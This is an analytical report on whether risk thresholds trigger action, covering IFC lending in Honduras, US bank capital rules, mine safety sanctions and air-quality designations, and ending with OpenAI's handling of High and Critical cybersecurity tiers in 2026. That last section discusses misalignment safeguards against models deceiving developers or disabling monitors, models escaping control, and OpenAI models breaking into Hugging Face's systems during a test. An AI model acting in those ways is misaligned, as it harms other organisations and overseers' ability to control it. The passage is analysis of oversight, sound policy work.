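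The ombudsman lists allegations that 100 people affiliated with the peasant movement were killed between 2010 and May 2013, and that at least 40 of the deaths were linked to Dinant's properties or guards. At least nine of Dinant's guards also died. The ombudsman had no power to determine who was responsible. Dinant said that the violence either had nothing to do with the company or was legitimate self-defence.

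IFC made its first supervision visit after the payment in March 2011, 16 months later. *Honduras*, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman's summary of the case, reports no sign that IFC had checked whether Dinant was meeting its duty to investigate credible allegations against its guards. The ombudsman blamed the failures partly on the structure of IFC's teams, which had to please the client, complete the deal and enforce the rules.

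A Category A rating would probably have led to a fuller assessment and closer scrutiny of the land disputes before approval. It might not have prevented the payment in November 2009, because the investment staff already had information that should have led them to withhold it. That later failure was in supervision, and a higher category would have helped only if it had brought in people willing to hold back the money.

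IFC rejected some of the findings and defended the investment, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IFC fails to act on human rights abuses in Honduras* (2014). Devex, an international development news site, reported that IFC said it had already fixed some of the shortcomings in its 2012 rules. IFC also gave Dinant a list of required improvements and reserved the right to cancel the investment if the company did not meet its obligations.

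IFC helped Dinant improve its policies on private guards, and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman credited IFC with learning from the case. But IFC never received the results of an outside inquiry into the allegations against the guards, so nobody could establish whether Dinant owed compensation. Dinant repaid the loan in April 2017, which ended IFC's financial leverage over the company. The ombudsman closed the case in November 2018 with its findings about the project only partly addressed.

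### When another bank does the classifying

IFC also lent to Dinant indirectly. In 2011 it invested $70 million in Ficohsa, Honduras's largest bank, which had lent millions to Dinant. The Bretton Woods Project's *Accountability mechanism strongly criticises IFC loan to Honduran bank* (2014) reports that the ombudsman found IFC had left serious allegations about Dinant out of its project documents.

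IFC depends on local banks like Ficohsa to classify the companies they lend to. IFC visited Ficohsa in 2015 and 2017 and concluded both times that the bank was in material compliance. The ombudsman replied in its *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* that IFC still had no assurance that the bank was assigning categories correctly.

About three quarters of the local lenders in the Independent Evaluation Group's sample had written a policy for managing environmental and social risks, but only about half of them carried one out satisfactorily. Lenders often put investments in Category C when they belonged in B, and IFC then learned too little about those investments.

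Large private banks have made a similar promise through the Equator Principles, voluntary standards for financing big projects. The principles started in 2003 and followed IFC's rules, and 67 institutions had adopted them by October 2009. The number of signatories does not show whether the banks refused any loans or supervised projects better, and careful banks may have been the first to sign. The evaluators cited global evidence that voluntary standards often fail to protect people from social harm when private companies adopt them. Many of IFC's local lenders also did not follow their own policies, even though they had signed contracts with IFC, which is a further reason for doubt.

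### Complaints from people affected

People who live near a project may know about risks that the lender missed. The World Bank created its Inspection Panel to hear their complaints after an outside commission found serious failures to enforce the Bank's policies at the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. IFC and MIGA got their ombudsman a few years later.

A complaint can overturn a project's risk category. In 2007 smallholders, indigenous groups and campaigners complained about two IFC projects in Southeast Asia that traded an agricultural commodity. IFC had placed both in Category C because they were trading facilities, even though the client also owned farms that supplied them. The ombudsman found that commercial pressure had dominated IFC's assessment. IFC accepted the findings on the category, and the World Bank Group's president halted new investment in the commodity until the group's institutions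 had agreed on a common approach.

By 2010 the World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 64 complaints and recommended 31 for investigation. It had found 110 breaches of policy, 63 of them involving environmental and social safeguards. Most of the safeguard breaches began with poor assessment or consultation before approval. This is some evidence against the evaluators' high marks for preparation, although the Panel only sees projects that someone has complained about. Devex's *Lessons from the World Bank Inspection Panel on environmental assessment* concludes from the Panel's cases that assessments often overlook social effects, such as people losing control of land, and that projects outside Category A can also be risky.

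The World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries by May 2026, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). That is few for a bank that approved about 2,500 operations in a single decade. Some projects cause no serious harm, but people harmed by other projects may not know about the Panel or may fear reprisals.

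Complaints are expensive for the Bank too. Managers told the evaluators that responding to a complaint cost between $120,000 and $1 million in staff time, or about $9,000 per project when averaged over all projects. One manager described a "culture of fear and paralysis". The ombudsman offered a cheaper way to handle complaints. It settled 32% of its complaints after an initial assessment, and fewer than 10% led to a full audit.

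Unlike the Inspection Panel, the ombudsman can open a case without a complaint, as it did with Dinant. The Bank Information Center, a group that campaigns on development banks, explains this difference in *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration of the World Bank* and says the ombudsman's power matters where people are afraid to complain. But the Panel accepts complaints before the Bank's board approves a project, when the borrower can still change the design.

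In June 2026 the boards of the World Bank Group decided to merge the Panel, the Bank's dispute resolution service and the ombudsman into one body. The World Bank (2026) said the new body would be independent of management, report directly to the boards and be easier for complainants to use. The Bank Information Center's *Statement on WBG Boards Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026), issued the same month, accused the boards of interfering with the ombudsman's work on IFC investments and reported that the ombudsman's head, Janine Ferretti, had resigned in response. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the policy guiding the merger has not been written yet, and campaigners still worry about the new body's independence.

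## Why do some thresholds trigger their action and others not?

A threshold is most likely to trigger its action when the law sets a specific number and a deadline, and requires officials to act unless they can justify doing nothing. An American law on weak banks works this way, and regulators close banks on time once they cross its threshold, but by then it is usually too late to prevent large losses. Where officials must first decide to act, a threshold can go unused for decades, as happened under an American law on dangerous mines.

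### Banks that run short of capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits through a fund that banks pay into.

During the banking crisis of the 1980s, regulators often let failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. In 1991 Congress responded with a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five tiers by their capital ratios. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the ratios in force during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan for more than a safe one, and core capital is mainly the owners' equity.

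| Tier | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Core capital / risk-weighted assets | Core capital / average total assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No deposits through brokers without permission |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to restore capital |
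| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Usually an order to raise capital or merge, limits on executives' pay |
| Critically undercapitalized | Any | Any | Any, if tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less | Closure, normally within 90 days |

A bank drops a tier if it misses any one of the ratios. In GAO's example, a fast-growing bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalized because of the last ratio alone.

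The U.S. Code sets these deadlines:

1. An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital.
2. The regulator generally has 60 days to decide whether to accept the plan.
3. Within 90 days of a bank's becoming critically undercapitalized, the regulator must put it in the hands of a receiver or conservator. The regulator can do something else only if the FDIC agrees that it would work better, and must record why.
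4. That alternative lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a fresh decision.
5. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the tier, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that meets several tests of recovery and that both the regulator and the FDIC certify as viable.

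Some of the restrictions, such as the ban on dividends, apply automatically. Regulators also know that if a bank's failure costs the insurance fund a large amount, currently more than $50 million in most years, an inspector general must report on how they supervised the bank and applied these rules.

The FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011) covers January 2006 to March 2010, when 117 banks became critically undercapitalized. Regulators closed 105 of them (90%) within 90 days and used extensions the law allows to close the other 12 within 129 days. Federal regulators said the "bright line" was easy for state regulators and bankers to understand. They also told GAO it helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to wait.

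### Why the losses stayed high

Congress wanted the system both to close banks promptly and to protect the insurance fund, but it did much less to protect the fund. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 270 banks went through prompt corrective action and then failed, and GAO found that all of them cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for another 25 banks that failed without first dropping below the capital thresholds. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, a difference that could be due to chance.

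The main reason is that a bank's capital doesn't shrink until the bank records a loss, which may be long after borrowers have stopped paying. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, but at the end of 2007 bad loans already made up 3.2% of assets at banks that would later fail, compared with 1% at healthy banks. According to the inspectors general, examiners gave failed banks one of the two worst overall ratings a median of 275 days before failure, whereas the banks became undercapitalized a median of only 107 days before. Of 108 failed banks that crossed the thresholds, 20 fell straight from adequate capital or better to the critical tier, skipping the stages at which the law expected them to recover.

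Reported capital was also too high. The inspectors general examined 190 failed banks whose books valued their assets at $175 billion. The FDIC's advisers put the value $64.7 billion lower:

64.7 / 175 = 37%

A bank whose capital equals 2% of its assets can absorb only a 2% fall in their value. The 37% figure is higher than the eventual loss because it was calculated as if the FDIC had to sell everything at once in a depressed market, but even a much smaller discount would have wiped out the capital.

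The same 1991 law also provided for earlier intervention. It told regulators to set standards, some of them numerical, for matters such as lending, management and earnings, and to take formal action against banks that fell short. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards and let regulators issue general guidelines instead. Regulators then hardly used the power. In just over four years, the regulator of national banks required 21 institutions to submit plans under it, and the FDIC used it twice.

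Regulators did use other powers. In a sample of 111 banks that became undercapitalized, 86% were under formal orders. Regulators issued most of these orders before capital fell below the minimum, but generally after the bank's finances had started to deteriorate. Examiners said it was hard to restrain a bank that still looked strong and profitable.

The closure rule may therefore be reliable partly because it applies so late. The owners of a bank with 2% capital have little equity left to protect, and waiting puts the insurance fund at risk. An earlier trigger would meet more resistance and catch more banks that were never going to fail. GAO accepted that trade-off and recommended that regulators consider adding early triggers. The council of financial regulators sent Congress a report discussing possible changes, according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress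 on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). The U.S. Code lists no amendment to the section after July 2010, so the statutory trigger is still capital.

### Mines with a pattern of violations

In March 1976, explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. *Pattern of Violations* (2013), a rule from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), recounts that the operator had fixed serious violations when inspectors cited them and then let them recur. In 1977 Congress gave the government a power aimed at such operators.

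The power covers "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those that could contribute seriously to a hazard. Once the agency notifies a mine that it has a pattern of them, each new one leads to an order removing everyone from the affected area except the people needed to fix the problem. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the mine remains subject to these orders until it goes 90 days without such a violation or an inspection of the entire mine finds none. Repeated closures could cost an operator far more than ordinary fines.

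Congress did not define a pattern, however, and it set no deadline for issuing a notice. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) describes what followed. The agency took nearly 13 years to issue regulations. Those regulations, from 1990, added two limits that Congress had not asked for:

- The agency could count only citations and orders that had become final, so a violation under appeal did not count. Some people had warned that this would encourage operators to contest every serious citation.
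- The agency had to warn a mine about a potential pattern and give it time to improve before issuing a notice.

District offices used their own judgement to screen mines for almost 17 more years. They imposed no sanctions, and most district managers said their offices had since destroyed the records.

After three fatal mine accidents in early 2006, the agency wrote a computer program to pick out the worst mines. It ran the program five times between 2007 and 2009:

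| Stage | Number of mines |
|---|---|
| The program flagged the mine | 89 |
| The agency sent a warning | 68 |
| The district manager recommended a pattern notice | 9 |
| The agency enforced the sanction | 0 |

Six mines received two warnings, so the 68 warnings went to 62 different mines.

The agency sent no warning in 21 cases, ten of them because of a quota. Managers worried about the time monitoring would take, and in one round they told districts to choose no more than one mine per field office and three per district. Ten of the other 11 mines had closed or recently improved.

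Six of the nine recommendations failed because of changes to the citations behind them. The department's own lawyers reviewed the citations in three cases, and an independent review commission modified them in the other three. One of those six mines had received a notice in 2008, but the agency did not enforce it after the commission's decision. In two more cases, a senior official decided against a notice because of factors such as employee training, and in the last, a new owner got extra time. The changes to the citations may have been justified, since inspectors can overstate a violation, but the agency never managed to use the sanction.

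On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The agency then discovered that a programming error had kept the mine off its most recent list. The auditors found more errors and ran a corrected version of the program on data from that May. The corrected version flagged 21 mines. The original flagged 17, missing five coal mines and wrongly including one.

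The warnings seem to have affected operators. Among warned mines that were still operating at the next evaluation, 94% had cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30%, and 77% had matched or beaten the national average for similar mines. Part of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because the program picked mines after an unusually bad period. And within about two years, 13 of the 62 mines (21%) had deteriorated enough to qualify for a second warning.

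### What changed after Upper Big Branch

The agency first put a mine on pattern status in 2011, 33 years after the law took effect, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The 1990 regulations still applied at the time, so the new attention after the disaster must have mattered as well as the later rule change.

In January 2013 the agency removed both of its self-imposed limits, so it could count violations without waiting for appeals and issue a notice without a prior warning. It also published its numerical criteria and an online tool that operators can use each month to check whether they meet them. Three mines, one in Kentucky and two in West Virginia, received the first notices under the new rule, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *MSHA issues first POV notices under new rule*.

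Two years later the agency found only one mine out of about 13,600 that needed further review, according to a press release reposted as *Recent Pattern of Violations reforms by MSHA led to* (2015). Joseph Main, then head of the agency, said in a U.S. Department of Labor statement that the industry no longer tolerated large numbers of serious violations. He may be right, since a credible threat should reduce the number of mines that need punishing. But some of the worst mines may also have closed, and operators who could see the criteria may have learned to stay just short of meeting them. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the fall in the number of flagged mines.

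### Factories in counties with dirty air

Air pollution rules offer a better test of whether a classification causes organizations to act differently. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government sets limits for common pollutants and designates counties that breach them as "nonattainment" areas. States must then regulate polluting factories in those counties more strictly. A large new plant, for example, has to install the cleanest equipment with little regard to cost. Factories in the same industry face looser rules in cleaner counties, so economists can compare the two groups.

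Michael Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, did this with data on American factories from 1967 to 1987. Some invented figures show the basic idea. Suppose that employment at polluting factories in designated counties falls by 8%, while employment at other factories in the same counties rises by 2%. The gap is 10 percentage points. In cleaner counties, employment falls by 1% at polluting factories and rises by 3% at the others, a gap of 4 points. The estimated effect of designation is the difference between the gaps:

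10 − 4 = 6 percentage points

This removes the effect of a local recession, which would hurt both kinds of factory in a county, and of a national slump in a polluting industry. It could still mislead if something else hurt polluting factories only in the designated counties.

Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987, designated counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to other counties. Some of the production moved to cleaner counties, so these figures don't measure national losses, but they are strong evidence that crossing the threshold changed what companies did.

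J. Vernon Henderson (1996), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation*, found that ozone pollution fell after counties received the designation, and that polluting industries tended to move to cleaner places. The threshold therefore improved the air in designated counties partly by moving pollution elsewhere.

A factory owner can't choose the county's tier, because federal officials set it using air monitor readings. This makes underclassification harder than in schemes where an organization assesses itself, but gaming is still possible. The ozone limit depended on the highest hourly readings, so a county could meet it by spreading traffic and production more evenly over the day, without reducing the total amount of either. Henderson found signs that this had happened.

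### When breaking the rule is cheaper

One explanation for failed thresholds is that the action costs more than the expected penalty for skipping it. Suppose that an action costs 50 and the penalty for skipping it is 100. If the chance of detection is 20%,

expected penalty = 0.20 × 100 = 20

which is less than 50, so a purely self-interested organization would break the rule. With a 60% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 60 and compliance is cheaper. The balance tips at 50%.

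An organization caught skipping the action may have to take it as well as pay the fine. If the two together cost 150 and the chance of being caught is 20%, breaking the rule costs 0.20 × 150 = 30 on average, which is still cheaper than complying. But complying now becomes cheaper once the chance of being caught exceeds about 33%, so an order to repair the failure can deter breaches even when the fine stays the same.

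The mining law fits this explanation well. The closures it threatened could have been very costly, but the agency never enforced them before 2011, so the expected penalty from them was zero. Operators still faced ordinary fines and closure orders. The warnings may have worked because they made the larger penalty look likely for the first time. The same reasoning applies to a plant manager who skips a proof test and to the fines in AI laws.

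Regulators also have reasons not to act. An official who closes a bank or part of a mine faces angry owners, lawsuits and perhaps a call from a politician. If the official waits, the harm may never come, or may come under a successor. The banking law discourages delay by requiring written reasons for it and a report after a large loss. But nobody had to explain each year why no mine had received a notice, and the inspector general's audit came only after 29 people had died.

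### Why shading a measurement can be cheaper still

An organization that wants to avoid a burdensome action can openly refuse to take it or skew the measurement so that the action no longer seems necessary. Skewing is harder to spot, and an organization caught doing it may be able to call it an honest mistake.

Take the same action, costing 50, and the same penalty of 100, and assume that an organization must also take the action if it is caught. Suppose that outsiders notice an open refusal 90% of the time but a shaded measurement only 10% of the time, and that the shading itself costs 5 in consultants' fees:

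| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 50 | 50 |
| Refuse openly | 0.90 × (100 + 50) | 135 |
| Shade the measurement | 5 + 0.10 × (100 + 50) | 20 |

Shading is by far the cheapest choice. Doubling the penalty to 200 raises its cost only to 30, which is still less than the cost of complying. If outsiders repeated enough measurements to catch shading 40% of the time, its cost would rise to 65 even with the original penalty, and complying would become the cheapest choice. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore gain more from repeating measurements than from seeking larger fines.

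If many organizations make their figures look slightly better than they are, the results tend to bunch on the favourable side of the threshold. Suppose regulators expect about 40 banks in each 0.1-percentage-point band. If they find 60 in the band just above the 8% line and 20 in the band just below it, about 20 banks have probably taken steps to get across. But some of those banks may have raised capital, as the law intends. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often stay clear of the thresholds by holding more capital than required. Bunching alone doesn't show which banks added capital and which postponed recording their losses.

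Later corrections show that undercapitalized banks often reported more capital than they had. Of the 314 undercapitalized banks that the FDIC supervised, 69 (22%) had amended their financial reports, usually because an examination had found problems, and the amendments generally lowered reported capital. The amendments don't show that the banks misreported on purpose. The banking inspectors general blamed optimistic forecasts and the difficulty of valuing assets in a falling market.

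In the mines, disputes over measurement decided whether crossing the threshold led to action. Six of the nine recommendations were dropped because someone modified the citations that the agency was counting. Operators have a legal right to contest a citation, but before 2013 the agency didn't count a citation while it was under appeal, even if the operator eventually lost. Similarly, EcoHealth's dispute with NIH was about what counted as viral growth.

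There is less evidence that warned mines aimed for the minimum needed to avoid a notice. A mine had to either cut its rate of serious violations by 30% or reach the national average. Since 94% met the first target and 77% met the second, at least 71% met both, though only one was required.

### Promises that were cheap to make

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a sensible plan may fail even when nobody is dishonest. In its example, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, and its best plan is to announce that it will never build flood defences there. But people know that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the government's better choice, so they ignore the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which arises when the action that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it is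 time to carry it out.

Before 1991, bank regulators wanted bankers to believe that failing banks would close, but with any particular bank they were tempted to wait for a recovery. If that temptation was delaying closures, the 1991 law that took away most of their discretion should have made them close banks sooner, and the evidence suggests that it did. The median bank that failed in the recent crisis had equity worth 1.76% of its assets one quarter before failure. For banks that failed between 1980 and 1994, the median was −1.03%, meaning that debts exceeded assets. The two crises differed in other ways, and book values were unreliable in both, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

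A commitment is weakest when the people it would burden can also rewrite it. Congress required firm standards for early intervention in 1991, soon after a wave of expensive bank failures, then loosened them three years later when the banks complained. IFC's payment to Dinant also fits, because a lender can easily agree in a contract to withhold money but finds it awkward to do so once a client is waiting.

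Time inconsistency explains less about the mines, because the agency committed itself to doing less in 1990, long before it had a particular mine to sanction. The inspector general blamed weak leadership and the competing demands of industry and unions.

### Rules that exist mainly on paper

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal rules because the rules make them look legitimate. If following the rules would interfere with daily work, the organization keeps the rules separate from the work and avoids inspecting the gap closely, a practice called decoupling. It differs from ordinary cheating because staff may sincerely support the rule and produce all the documents while working as before.

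The improvement plans that warned mines submitted ranged from one page to more than 80. Submitting any plan gave the operator more time, because the agency then had 90 days from the date of the plan to complete its inspection, instead of 60 days from the warning. The agency neither approved the plans nor checked whether operators carried them out. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency could not show that the plans had contributed to the later fall in violations.

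Decoupling is harder when the required action shows up in figures that outsiders already collect. If a bank pays a forbidden dividend or grows too fast, its next quarterly report will show it. A factory's closure or relocation is equally visible. But an organization can write an improvement plan without changing anything that an inspector counts.

### Lack of capacity

Some agencies can't do what a threshold requires. The mine agency's quotas are the clearest example. Ten flagged mines received no warning because managers thought they lacked the staff to monitor them. But a staff shortage doesn't explain any of the nine failed recommendations, because the agency had already done the monitoring in those cases.

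The FDIC faced a far larger surge, with 157 bank failures in 2010 alone, and its insurance fund had fallen below zero the year before. But it could raise money from the industry, and in November 2009 it ordered banks to pay three years of premiums in advance, about $45 billion. The 90-day rule also gives potential buyers and the FDIC division that sells failed banks time to examine a bank's books. Congress had given the FDIC the means to meet its deadline, but it set the FDA a deadline for the Class III backlog without providing such means, and the agency missed it by more than 20 years.

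## What did OpenAI do when its models reached High and Critical in cybersecurity?

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards at both thresholds, but each time it did less than its own framework required on the plainest reading. In February 2026 it released a model in the High tier without the protections against the model's own misbehaviour that the framework appears to require. In August it found that another model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the tier at which the framework calls for a halt to development. It paused some of the work and released Astra four weeks later.

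OpenAI writes the thresholds, tests the models, assigns the tiers and decides when its safeguards are good enough.

### What the framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took its current form in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Its aim is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cybersecurity it has two tiers:

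| Tier | What the model can do | What OpenAI commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Apply security controls, add safeguards against misuse before outside release, and add safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

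Misuse is when a person uses the model to do harm, and misalignment is when the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or disabling a monitor. The High tier mostly restricts release, but the Critical tier also restricts development, because a Critical model could do damage before customers have access to it.

OpenAI assigns a tier as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests with scores, set in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a threshold.
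2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests.
3. The group recommends a tier and judges whether the planned safeguards are enough.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group.
5. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

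Outside experts test a model only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

The framework's appendix describes safeguards and security controls for High but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis written when the framework was new, pointed out this gap. It also criticized the High standard for requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without specifying how much assurance would be sufficient.

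The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI did not cite this provision in its August and September posts about Astra.

### GPT-5.3-Codex reaches High

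OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, explains that it was the first to reach the required score on all three of the company's tests, which consisted of hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.

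OpenAI classified the model as High because it could not rule High out, although it did not think these results proved that the model was High. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop an attack, and the model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage scenarios run by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI could have argued for the lower tier on this evidence, and choosing High instead is the kind of buffer that Karnofsky recommended.

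To guard against misuse, OpenAI then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added an automatic monitor that could block dangerous answers, and required identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions. Testers hired to defeat the monitor spent 1,375 hours and found six methods that each worked on all six of their sample requests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a general method of its own in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these weaknesses should not delay the release, because an attacker would still face other layers of protection.

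The safeguards against misalignment were much weaker. OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of its coding models for about five months, but the monitor reviewed the models' actions only after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal use, but argued that the standard did not apply.

### The dispute over autonomy

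OpenAI said in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards for a High model only when the model's hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

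The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and, as a result, a new California law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who had read the relevant documents and wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". The framework mentions the issue in four places:

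| Part of the framework | What it contains | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards for High cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy | The critics |
| Description of the risk from High cybersecurity | A warning that a model which also has long-range autonomy could escape OpenAI's controls | OpenAI |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment report for an autonomous model that is High in any category | Unclear |
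| Examples of misalignment safeguards | Proof that the model can't act autonomously, as one way to meet the standard | The critics |

The critics' interpretation is better. On OpenAI's interpretation, the misalignment requirement in the cybersecurity tier would add very little, because the entry on long-range autonomy already covers any High model with such autonomy. This isn't conclusive, since that entry is labelled a "potential response". The examples in the appendix suggest a simpler interpretation, in which the safeguards are always required but OpenAI, which has the burden of proof, can meet the requirement by showing that the model can't act alone for long.

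However, the ambiguity was apparent well before anyone had a reason to defend GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI did not invent it to excuse the release. The early analysis of the framework said that High cybersecurity "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy.

Even on OpenAI's own interpretation, the company needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it had no robust test for that. It relied instead on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that this was inconsistent. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, so he thought it should also have assumed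 long-range autonomy until it could rule that out.

The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% on Terminal-Bench, up from 64% for its predecessor. American government testers found it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and the system card mentions "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model still failed the hardest simulated attacks. This evidence isn't enough to determine whether the model met OpenAI's definition, so there is reason to doubt that OpenAI could safely claim the exemption.

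The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI announced its interpretation in the system card for the model exempted by that interpretation. EcoHealth had also interpreted its own growth limit after the experiment, but NIH could eventually dispute that interpretation and penalize EcoHealth. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before an AI company releases a model.

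The High tier soon covered more than coding models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes the company's first general-purpose model with High cybersecurity safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it complies with laws in California and the European Union and covers some internal uses in which a model might get around oversight. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

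### Astra reaches Critical

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was developing it at the same time, so the company's responses to the incident and to Astra's test results overlapped.

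Most of the dates come from three OpenAI posts published in 2026: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*. In the table, reinforcement learning means training that rewards a model for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped its leading models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work case by case |
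| 7 August | Announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
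| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity functions limited to selected users |

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that a model might have crossed a risk threshold, and it published that conclusion the next day. EcoHealth took far longer to report its disputed virus result.

OpenAI also designated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that classification. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. The threshold calls for flaws of every severity in "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could have kept Astra in the lower tier until it had results from more kinds of system.

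### Did OpenAI halt development?

Read strictly, "halt further development" means that all work to improve the model must stop until a Critical standard exists. OpenAI did not stop all such work. It wrote in its 18 August post that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, but that some Astra training and evaluation already met the new security requirements. Smaller-scale training also continued, partly to test the safeguards.

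If the strict version of the rule applied from 7 August, when OpenAI made its finding, the company broke it by continuing some development. If it applied only from 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the tier, the work in August was allowed.

The earlier date fits OpenAI's past conduct better. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that tier out, and uncertainty should call for at least as much caution at Critical, where the possible harm is greater. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical. But that provision doesn't mention a halt, so it doesn't settle the matter.

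A more lenient reading gives more weight to the word "until", so that work must halt only until OpenAI specifies a suitable standard. OpenAI listed stricter controls on 7 August and paused the Astra work that did not meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan that day as slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On this reading, OpenAI mostly fulfilled the rule's purpose, because it stopped the riskier work until it could protect that work better.

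The lenient reading also makes the commitment much weaker than an outsider who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected. The framework sets no minimum length for a halt and requires no outside approval of the standard, so OpenAI could finish writing the standard on the day it found that a model was Critical and never stop work.

The pauses also did little to delay Astra itself, which was released only 27 days after the first warning. The longest pause applied to larger training runs for future versions of Astra. The pauses may have been expensive because they delayed work at the front of a very competitive industry, but OpenAI did not publish the cost.

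### Was there a Critical standard?

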